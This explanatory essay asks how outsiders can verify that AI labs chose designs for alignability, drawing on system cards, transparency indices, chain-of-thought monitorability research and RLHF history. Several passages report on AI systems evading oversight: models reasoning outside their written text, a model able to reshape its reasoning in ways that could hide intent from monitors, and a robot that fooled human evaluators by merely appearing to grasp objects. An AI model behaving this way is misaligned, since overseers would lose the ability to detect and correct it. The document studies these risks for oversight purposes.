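# Verifying from outside whether an AI lab made a design choice for alignability

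## What it means to say a design was chosen for alignability

Companies that develop large AI models sometimes justify a technical decision on safety grounds, saying that it makes a model easier to align, understand or oversee. They give these reasons in launch posts, interviews and technical reports, and outsiders can rarely check them directly. Alignability is how easy a design makes it to give an AI system the intended goals, to understand it and to oversee it. A design choice is a decision about a model's training or its architecture (the fixed structure of computations that turns input into output) that had at least one real alternative.

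A lab might say, for example, "we limited this technique to keep the model's reasoning readable". OpenAI researchers said something close to this about the model GPT-6 Astra, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, where the technique was one that lets a model compute for longer between one written word and the next. The sentence sounds like a single claim, but it contains five:

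1. Description: the design is as the lab describes it. The technique exists and the lab did limit it.
2. Benefit: the limit makes the model easier to align or to oversee.
3. Cost: the lab had a real alternative and lost something by giving it up, such as speed, money or performance.
4. Timing: people at the lab considered the safety reason before they made the decision.
5. Decisiveness: without the safety reason, the lab would have chosen differently.

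An engineer with enough access could test the description and the benefit on the model, and estimate the cost by building the alternative. Timing and decisiveness depend on what happened inside the company, so no test of the finished model can establish them.

### Layers, tokens and written reasoning

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and runs the whole stack again. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in a modern frontier model at around 100.

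Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a grader scores the results, and the procedure makes whatever led to high scores more likely.

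A model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass through its layers. To do more, a reasoning model writes out intermediate results and reads them back in before it answers or acts, much as a person writes down the working in a long calculation. Researchers call this text the chain of thought.

Chain of thought is useful for oversight because any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information inside a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, and that the written tokens are its only way back down. Pretraining on human writing makes models tend to use that text roughly as people would, so people can usually follow it. Where reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, nothing directly pushes the reasoning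 to look harmless, so it may reveal an intention that the answer would leave out. A second AI system can read the reasoning and flag what looks dangerous, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes as potentially far more effective than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a model's relevant behaviour and intentions from what it writes and does.

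Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing its reasoning down. On easier tasks, they note, the model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that it isn't also doing reasoning it leaves unwritten. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so the protection may also be shrinking. A lab that says it kept reasoning readable is therefore claiming credit for something that overseers want and may be losing.

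### How the five claims come apart

Suppose a lab drops a technique because it needs too much memory. The resulting model has to write out more of its reasoning, which helps overseers, and a few weeks later someone on the communications team notices this benefit and adds it to the launch post. The post describes the design and its benefit accurately, but safety played no part in the decision.

A second lab gives up a faster design purely because its researchers believe a slower one will be easier to oversee, but they turn out to be wrong. The lab's motive is sincere and it sacrifices speed, but it gets no oversight benefit. At a third lab, managers read a safety memo against a technique in March and drop the technique in April, but they would have dropped it anyway because it had already failed to train reliably. The safety concern comes before the decision but is not decisive. A fourth lab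 finds that two designs perform equally well and lets safety break the tie, so safety is decisive but requires no sacrifice. A fifth lab adopts a limit for safety reasons, but its engineers relax the limit in a later training run and nobody corrects the published account, which is now false even though the original motive was real.

The claims are partly dependent, since alignability cannot have been the decisive reason for a design unless somebody considered it first. But considering alignability does not mean it was decisive, and evidence that a design helps with alignability is not evidence of why a lab adopted it.

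Chain of thought is the clearest real case of a design that benefits safety but wasn't chosen for that reason. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a paper on how well one model can check another's reasoning, says models write out their reasoning "principally because doing so improves their performance". Astral Codex Ten says the scratchpad was purely meant to improve capability and happened to be very good for safety. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk given while he worked at OpenAI, said "we were lucky" and recalled that ten years earlier researchers had expected agents to reason in opaque lists of numbers. A lab may still have later made a narrower decision for the sake of oversight, such as leaving the reasoning unedited in training, but the presence of readable reasoning in a product is no evidence that anybody chose it for safety.

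Even the benefit claim has several parts. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) treat monitoring as dependent on five conditions: the written reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, be in readable language, reflect the model's actual computation, allow a monitor to catch harmful behaviour, and add something to what the monitor could learn from actions alone. A lab's statement that it kept reasoning "readable" addresses only one of these conditions.

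Experiments support the distinction. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had an open model analyse computer code for security flaws. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one step of its written reasoning changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is some evidence, of borderline statistical significance, that the written reasoning was connected to the model's computation. But a jury of three other models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. Always giving the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. In a second study, a monitor did well at spotting when a hint had changed a model's answer, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so it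 is unclear whether the reasoning helped. A lab could therefore keep its promise about readability without improving oversight of its model.

### Tests for a prior reason

A prior reason is one that people considered before a decision and that influenced it. An after-the-fact reason is one that somebody first supplied once the decision had been made. The two can have identical wording, so the wording cannot tell them apart. Evidence favours a prior reason only in so far as it is likelier to turn up when the reason came first than when it came later:

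odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the reason was prior ÷ chance of the evidence if it was not)

In an example with invented figures, an outsider starts out 50% confident that a lab had a safety reason before it chose a design. If nine in ten labs with such a reason would mention it at launch, and eight in ten labs without one would claim it too, hearing the claim raises the outsider's confidence only to about 53%. If six in ten labs with a prior reason would have a memo stating it from before the decision, against one in twenty of the others, finding the memo raises it from 50% to about 92%. Five kinds of evidence can help distinguish the two cases.

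*A dated record from before the decision* could be a design memo, the minutes of a meeting or the plan for an experiment comparing readability under both designs. Judges use the same method on governments. In 2019, the US Supreme Court compared the official reason for a citizenship question on the census with the record of how officials had reached the decision. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer considering an architecture without monitorable reasoning should document its decision in the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. That would help, but a system card normally comes out with the finished model, long after engineers have settled the architecture, so an account written then is not a record from before the decision. Published research can show that people at a lab knew the case for readable reasoning, but not whether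 anyone raised it when a particular design was under discussion. For example, the paper by Korbak and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so people at all three companies knew the case by 2025. The lack of a public memo is only weak evidence that alignability was not the reason, since labs keep nearly all such documents private.

A sacrifice that the lab accepted is evidence that it chose a design for alignability, because a lab that merely wants a good story has little reason to make one. For example, Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a lab could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, matching its capability and improving monitorability but using more computing power. Davies and Bearman observe that each developer may hesitate to make such sacrifices without assurance that competitors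 will do the same, so a lab that makes them alone provides fairly strong evidence. However, the sacrifice must be a net loss. If the abandoned technique was also expensive to run, the lab may have gained overall. The lab must also have expected the loss when it made the decision, since a loss discovered later is not evidence of motive.

Investors like to hear about performance, regulators about caution, and engineers about what works. If a lab tells all of them that it held a technique back for the sake of oversight, and told them so before anyone criticised the model, it is less likely to have invented the reason. This consistency is easy to overrate, because a company can repeat a prepared line indefinitely, and an engineer who talks about memory use at a technical conference isn't necessarily contradicting a colleague who talks about safety elsewhere. The most telling evidence is a reason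 that changes after events have made the old one awkward.

The choice should fit the lab's stated reason better than it fits rival explanations. Suppose a lab caps its use of a technique, and its own tests show that performance keeps rising beyond the cap while monitorability starts to fall there. Safety then explains where the lab set the cap, and saving money does not. If performance had already levelled off, both explanations fit. The choice should also be consistent with the lab's other practices. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better next-token prediction and some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows. If a lab limits one of these to keep reasoning readable but never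 measures the others, its choice fits the stated reason only loosely.

Fit is also harder to judge because parts of alignability can conflict. Rewarding a model for good reasoning steps may make it safer, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this could be the right approach even if it degrades monitorability. A lab could cite alignability whether it trained on the reasoning or left it alone, so citing it does little to explain the lab's choice.

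When a lab first decides to limit a technique, safety and self-interest may both favor the decision. If the technique later becomes cheap and competitors adopt it, the lab has to choose between the two, and its choice is evidence about its motive. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting a substantial decrease in the model's monitorability, and they infer that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The episode is weaker evidence about motive, because a company can care about readable reasoning but care about capability more.

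### Mixed motives and the decisive reason

None of these tests requires alignability to be the only motive. Davies and Bearman say that most frontier developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but all of them also have to work within budgets and compete with rivals. Readable reasoning also helps with ordinary engineering. Korbak and colleagues mention that developers use it to notice faulty evaluations, including ones spoiled by software bugs. An engineer who argues for keeping reasoning readable may want both the safety and the engineering benefits, and may never have distinguished between them.

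Mixed motives barely weaken the claim that a safety reason was prior, but they make it very hard to establish that the reason was decisive. Let *s* be the weight a lab gives to a design's safety benefit, *m* the weight it gives to the design's other advantages, such as lower running costs, and *a* the weight it gives to everything that favours the alternative. The lab picks the design when *s* + *m* is greater than *a*. Safety was decisive only if *m* was less than *a*.

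In this example, the safety argument for a design has strength *s* = 2, the financial argument has strength *m* = 3, and the argument for the alternative has strength *a*. The lab chooses the design if *s* + *m* is greater than *a*. If *a* is 4, the lab needed both considerations, so both were decisive. If *a* is 2.5, money alone would have been enough, so safety was not decisive, however sincerely people discussed it. If *a* is 1, either consideration alone would have been enough, so neither was decisive, although both counted. In all three cases, an outsider could see the same design, the same memo with the same date and the same public statement. The cases differ only in the strength of the argument for the option the lab did not take, which often nobody wrote down.

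People within a company may also weigh the reasons for a design differently. Researchers may propose a limit for safety, a finance team may approve it for the savings, and a chief executive may sign off on it without much thought about either. Asking them is of limited help, because they would have to say what they would have done in circumstances that did not arise, and they have an interest in the answer. The closest thing to an experiment is a later decision about whether to keep the limit when safety is the only remaining reason for it. Even then, an outsider learns only how the lab weighs safety at that later date, when different people may be in charge.

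## What labs' public documents disclose, from GPT-4 to Astra

An outsider trying to find out what design a lab chose and why will usually start with the technical report or, more often now, the system card that the lab publishes at launch. In these documents, the largest closed labs disclose a great deal about how a model behaves and very little about how they made it.

### GPT-4 and the reasons for secrecy

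OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in one paragraph how the company made the model. GPT-4 was a transformer that OpenAI pretrained on public and licensed data, then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training. OpenAI withheld everything else about the architecture, including the model's size, along with the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" without saying which mattered more.

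A day after GPT-4's launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding details about the model (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected this to change as models became more powerful.

These were reasons for keeping a design secret, not for choosing it. Sutskever's answer is still fairly good evidence that competition mattered more than safety, because he ranked safety second even though it is the more flattering reason. Vincent also raised a motive that the report does not mention, the legal risk of having trained on copyrighted text. Sutskever replied that OpenAI withheld its training data for much the same reason as the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). He did not respond when asked whether the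 company could rule out pirated material in that data.

The GPT-4 report explains one engineering decision. OpenAI built its training software so that it could predict a large model's performance from small ones, primarily because tuning a very large run by trial and error isn't feasible. OpenAI adds that knowing a model's capabilities in advance can improve decisions about alignment and safety. The report could have misleadingly presented safety as the main reason, and outsiders would have had no way to tell.

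OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's score on a programming test before training had finished, to show that they were not made in hindsight. It based the forecasts on models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. A lab could record its reasons for a design in the same way, but the record would help outsiders only if they could confirm its date.

### OpenAI's system cards from GPT-5 to Astra

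Three later OpenAI documents, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each have a short section called "Model Data and Training". The paragraph on reasoning is the same in all three, apart from the names of the models. It says that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning and that its models are "trained to think before they answer". They learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, which OpenAI says also helps them follow its safety policies. The paragraph does not cover the models' architecture, what tasks they practise on, how OpenAI scores them, or whether the scoring takes the written reasoning into account.

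The paragraph on data shrank from about 100 words in March 2026 to a single 23-word sentence by September, in the Astra card, which is nearly 250,000 characters long. The March version listed the data's sources (the public internet, partner companies, users, human trainers and researchers) and described filters for personal information and harmful content. The September version mentions "diverse datasets" and a filter for personal information.

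The cut matters because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to alignment improvements that range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It makes this claim in the summary that opens the Astra card, also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI is claiming to have made a design choice for alignment, but the section on data doesn't explain what it added or removed. An outsider therefore can't tell what the alternative was, whether it would have produced a more capable model, or how much of the improvement came from this change.

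Some information about the design appears outside the training section. The GPT-5 card opens by describing GPT-5 as a system of several models, with a fast one for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. OpenAI trains the router on signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. OpenAI presents this design as a way to match effort to the question and does not connect it with oversight.

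The Astra card mentions architecture in its discussion of monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than earlier models at following instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning. Among passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a bad sign for oversight, since a model that can shape its reasoning at will may be able to hide things in it. OpenAI writes that it is still investigating the cause but is "quite confident" that the changes are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". It does not say whether or how the architecture changed, which is the point in dispute over recurrence in Astra. OpenAI is also "fairly confident" that grading the written reasoning put no significant direct pressure on the model. An outsider would need details of the training runs to check either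 causal claim.

The cards disclose much more about how OpenAI trains models to behave. Its earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with safe-completions, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the company's safety policy. OpenAI names the old method, explains that it worked badly when a user's intentions were unclear, and reports controlled experiments comparing the two. However, it found that the new method made models both safer and more helpful. Because OpenAI reports no tradeoff, outsiders can learn little from the choice about how much weight it gives to safety.

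A smaller change in GPT-5.4 concerns when a model operating a computer should stop and ask for confirmation. OpenAI previously trained in a single policy, but now trains the model to follow whatever policy appears in its instructions. OpenAI says this lets it correct the policy quickly if problems emerge, which is an oversight reason, and lets developers adapt the policy to their own products, which is a commercial one. OpenAI does not rank the two reasons in the system card.

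When OpenAI mentions a cost, it is usually the cost of a safeguard. It reports that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. This is a sacrifice of a kind, but the monitoring is separate from the finished model and OpenAI could switch it off at any time, so it is not evidence about why the company built the model as it did.

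OpenAI revised the Astra card at least three times in the month after its release and, according to the changelog, rewrote parts of the alignment section on September 9. An outsider who quotes a system card as evidence of what a lab said at launch should check that the quoted text was in the original version.

### Anthropic and Google

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) opens much like OpenAI's, describing the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The card for an earlier model,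 Claude Mythos Preview, has about one page on "Training data and process" and also covers dangerous capabilities, alignment and the model's welfare.

Anthropic does publish a safety reason for having two versions. Fable 5 is for general use, so it has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, released in September, describes the same arrangement. Like OpenAI's monitoring, this arrangement concerns the safeguards around a model. Both versions have the same weights (the parameters after training), so the difference between them doesn't show why Anthropic chose the model's architecture.

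Google has disclosed slightly more about architecture. Its 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models identifies them as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only some of the network's specialised parts. Google justifies this design on economic grounds, because it allows a large total capacity without a matching rise in the cost of processing each token. Google does not give the number or size of the parts.

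### Model specifications and safety frameworks

Labs also publish model specifications, which state how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, includes principles for how its models should treat teenagers, and OpenAI trains its models to understand the document by working through examples of how its principles apply. A lab can seek the same behavior with many different architectures and training methods, so OpenAI can replace a model's whole design without changing the Model Spec.

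Anthropic's constitution, the document that plays this role for Claude, is a partial exception. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains why it mostly tries to cultivate good judgement in its models and uses few fixed rules. One concern is that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where it helps nobody may draw a bad general lesson about what sort of agent it is. This is a choice about training, with a real alternative and a reason that concerns alignment. For any model Anthropic trained afterwards, the constitution is also a public record that predates the training. It doesn't cover architecture, and it can't show whether Anthropic would have preferred the same approach for commercial reasons, since customers also tend to dislike rigid assistants.

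A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as an approach to tracking and preparing for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company responded with measures such as encrypting saved copies of the model, restricting who could use it internally and pausing work that did not comply.

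Frameworks of this kind are meant to base safeguards on what a model can do, regardless of its design. Two models that are equally good at breaking into computers require the same safeguards, even if one reasons in plain English and the other in lists of numbers. This makes sense for a policy on dangerous capabilities, but a lab can fully comply with its framework while moving to an architecture that is much harder to oversee.

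The Astra card comes closest to setting a threshold for overseeability. In it, OpenAI promises not to accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. If OpenAI kept this promise, the limit could rule out some designs. But the passage does not specify the limit, so outsiders can't yet tell whether a future model has crossed it.

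### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic survey of what labs disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each answer, and the companies then had a chance to object. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (October 2026) still reported it as the current edition.

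Four indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) cover whether a company discloses its model's basic properties (including size, components and architecture), a detailed description of the architecture, any other models it derives from, and the time and computing power needed to run it on a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI satisfied none of the four. They mostly did much better on indicators about model behaviour, such as whether a company discloses which behaviours it permits and prohibits.

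| Company and model | Information about the model | Policy on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 75% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 75% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 75% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 100% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 75% | 50% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 75% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 75% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 67% |

Google scores zero even though it names its type of architecture, because the basic indicator requires several facts together. The scores describe the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's later cards give little reason to expect better results now.

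Only five of the 13 companies described their architecture in detail. On training, Wan and colleagues found that roughly half disclosed the stages of development and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter.

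Wan and colleagues point out that pressures common to the whole industry cannot account for such large differences between companies. Those pressures include competition, an obvious explanation for the secrecy, and security, which some companies still cite, as OpenAI did in 2023. Writer, which sells access to its model without releasing the weights, scored 75% on information about the model, so a closed lab can publish these facts. However, Writer and IBM are not racing to build the most capable model and probably have less to lose from disclosure.

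The Index contains little about companies' reasons for their choices. Some indicators cover the purpose of synthetic data or of data processing, but none covers why a company chose its architecture. Two indicators on mitigations, the measures a company takes after pretraining to reduce risks, come closest. Eight companies list their mitigations, and five of those companies connect them to particular risks. Wan and colleagues note that without this connection, it is difficult to determine why a company adopted a measure.

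Missing code also makes it harder to check what a lab gave up by choosing a design. An outsider needs the training code, as well as a great deal of money, to train the alternative for comparison. IBM was the only company in the Index to release code that would let others train its model. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which covers a wider Stanford survey of the field, likewise reports that developers rarely share training code, so customers have to judge models mainly by their observed performance and documentation.

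### Technical reports from open-weight labs

An open-weight lab, which publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run, also has to disclose most of the architecture, because the weights are useless without instructions for arranging them into layers. Outsiders can then check the lab's description against the model. For example, they could fairly easily test a claim that the model passes its internal states through the same layers only a certain number of times.

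These labs mostly give efficiency as the reason for their design choices. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model from which it later trained DeepSeek-R1, describes the architecture's two main features in detail. One compresses the information the model stores about earlier tokens, and the other is a version of the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek presents them as ways to make the model cheap to train and efficient to run. There is no reason to doubt this, since both features save resources and the company had limited access to advanced chips.

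One passage in DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 is closer to the kind of claim a safety-minded lab might make, because it describes a design choice, an alternative, a benefit and a measured loss in performance. During reinforcement learning, the model began to mix languages in its chain of thought. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, found that this slightly reduced performance, and kept it anyway because people preferred reasoning they could read. If DeepSeek had instead said that it wanted to make the model easier to oversee, the lost performance would have been evidence for that motive. Many safety researchers would also rather not reward the reasoning itself.

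The table below compares what each type of document usually provides for each of the five claims.

| Document | Description | Benefit | Cost | Timing | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lab's technical report or system card | Little on architecture, more on training for behaviour | Often test results for the finished model, seldom for one design choice | Rarely, and mostly for safeguards | No, since it appears after the decision | No |
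| Model specification | Wanted behaviour only | Sometimes argued, not measured | Rarely | Only for later models, and only if it gives reasons | No |
| Safety framework | Thresholds and responses only | No | No | Shows when a policy existed, not why a lab chose a design | No |
| Open-weight lab's technical report | Yes, and outsiders can check it against the weights | Yes, but mostly for efficiency and performance | Sometimes, from experiments comparing designs | Rarely | Rarely |
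| Press interview | Rarely in detail | Asserted | Sometimes admitted | Only from memory | Sometimes a ranking of reasons, as with GPT-4 |

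## What research papers establish: human feedback and models built to be understood

A research paper may appear years before a company has a product to defend, whereas a system card comes out after the lab has made its decisions. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, partly for safety reasons. It later became a standard way to train chatbots. Anthropic in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 published changes to the transformer meant to make models easier to understand, but neither company reported using its change in a product.

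### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what a system does. This is easy to write for a video game with points and hard to write for cleaning a table. If designers settle for a simple formula that roughly captures what they want, the system may earn a high score without doing what they want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgement in three steps:

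1. People compare outputs. In the 2017 experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one.
2. A reward model learns their preferences. This is a second neural network, which learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
3. The main model trains against the reward model. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn high predicted scores, and its new behaviour supplies new clips for people to compare.

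Suppose the reward model gives two clips total scores of *R*₁ and *R*₂. It then predicts that a person will prefer the first clip with this probability:

*P* = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scored option about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. That lowers the 73% to about 71%.

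The reward model makes the method practical because it can score far more behaviour than people could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. A lab can train a chatbot with the same three steps, using pairs of written answers instead of clips.

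### The reasons researchers gave in 2017

Christiano and colleagues first argue that their work would be useful, because many tasks have goals that are hard to specify and overcoming this would greatly expand the possible impact of reinforcement learning. In the next paragraph they connect the same difficulty to concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and describe communicating people's actual objectives as a significant step towards addressing those concerns. They then list four requirements for a solution, all of which a company with no interest in safety could also have written: it should work for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, let non-experts teach the system, scale to large problems, and need little feedback.

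OpenAI's announcement of June 13, 2017 reverses the order. Its first sentence presents the method as a step towards building safe AI systems, because getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI describes the post as representative of its safety team's work and names DeepMind's safety team as its partner. DeepMind (2017) published its own announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, a day earlier. It also places the work within technical AI safety and mentions the practical advantages.

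The emphasis varies with the audience, but the two reasons are compatible and both appear from the start. The date of the safety reason is also unusually well established, because it doesn't depend on a web page that the company could edit. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported the work on June 13 as an attempt to make AI safer. ChatGPT came out more than five years later, so nobody at OpenAI can have invented the safety reason to sell it.

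OpenAI also published a case in which training on human feedback failed. A simulated robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human judges approved, and the reward model learned from their approval. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The method rewards whatever looks good to the evaluator, which can differ from what the evaluator wants. A lab can therefore have a sincere, well-documented safety reason for using human feedback while the method's benefit for alignment remains in doubt.

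### Christiano's account and its critics

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT's launch, Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He had left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI involved people evaluating a model's actions and training it to produce actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He hoped more elaborate versions, such as having AI systems help people judge, might fix some of this. But they too depended on expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered such training impractical, so RLHF was meant to show that it could work.

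Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI, he considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. A larger team began applying the method to language models in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. After a follow-up paper, the method seemed "production-ready", and some of the team started using it in OpenAI's products. That effort later became a separate team.

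Christiano has an interest in how people remember this work, since some in the AI safety community blame it for speeding up AI, but the 2017 publications support the first part of his account. They cannot support the part about products, which came later, and he says little about why OpenAI's managers wanted to use the method in them. The researchers who developed RLHF had a prior safety reason, but the people who approved its use in products may have had quite different reasons.

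Christiano's critics mostly dispute the effects of the work, not his motives. In the comments on his post, one critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that the effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that OpenAI's underlying models had improved greatly since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easier to use, and that its designers had built it for conversation. He thought training on good example dialogues, without a reward model, would have worked about as well.

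The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to commenters who cited OpenAI's documentation, the company trained the first on highly rated outputs and the second against a reward model. Christiano described the resulting differences as real but modest. Another commenter pointed out that the models might also have differed in their training data, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

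The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, whose erratic behaviour had embarrassed the company. The critic argued that if Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, this showed that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But the argument relied on an outsider's guess about Microsoft's training, and others thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly. The dispute about ChatGPT's total effect narrowed somewhat when the critic explained that the $10 billion was a share of $200 billion to $500 billion in annual AI investment. Christiano said he could probably agree if investment was defined that broadly. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks.

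Another objection is that safety researchers either achieved nothing by developing RLHF first, because companies would have developed it anyway, or gave companies a commercial tool they would otherwise have lacked. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters, and that any commercial harm must be weighed against the benefits.

The critic's account and Christiano's both make it hard to argue that safety was decisive for RLHF's eventual use in chatbots. If the critic is right, RLHF removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, so a company had ample reason to adopt it for money alone. Christiano says his team worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially" and that others would have done so once it mattered. On his view, safety explains why OpenAI had the method early, but the industry would have adopted it even without a safety reason.

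Adopting RLHF was not a sacrifice either, because labs that pay people for their judgements get a more useful assistant in return. Even in 2017, agents trained on human feedback sometimes did better than agents trained on the game's own score. A lab's use of RLHF in a product is therefore almost no evidence that it cares about alignability. A better test would be what the lab asks its evaluators to reward when users prefer an answer that is false or unsafe.

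### Softmax Linear Units

In June 2022 Anthropic published a modified transformer designed specifically for interpretability, the effort to understand what happens inside a model. Each layer of a transformer contains many neurons, units that output a number. Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron represented one recognisable concept, but many respond to several unrelated ones. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats' heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

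Superposition is a leading explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several concepts. A model performs better if it can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, even though the concepts then interfere with each other somewhat. If this is right, removing the overlap should make the model perform worse.

Anthropic's researchers changed the activation function, the formula that a layer applies to its neurons' values before passing them on. The usual formula treats each neuron separately. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes neurons compete, by multiplying each value by a share that depends on how large it is compared with the others:

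SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

If four neurons have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, they come out almost unchanged. If all four have the value 1, each shrinks to a quarter. Spreading a concept across several neurons therefore weakens it, which encourages the model to learn to give concepts their own neurons.

A model with SoLU alone performed like an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller, so a lab would need a model roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large to recover the lost performance. The researchers then added an extra LayerNorm, which rescales SoLU's output. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

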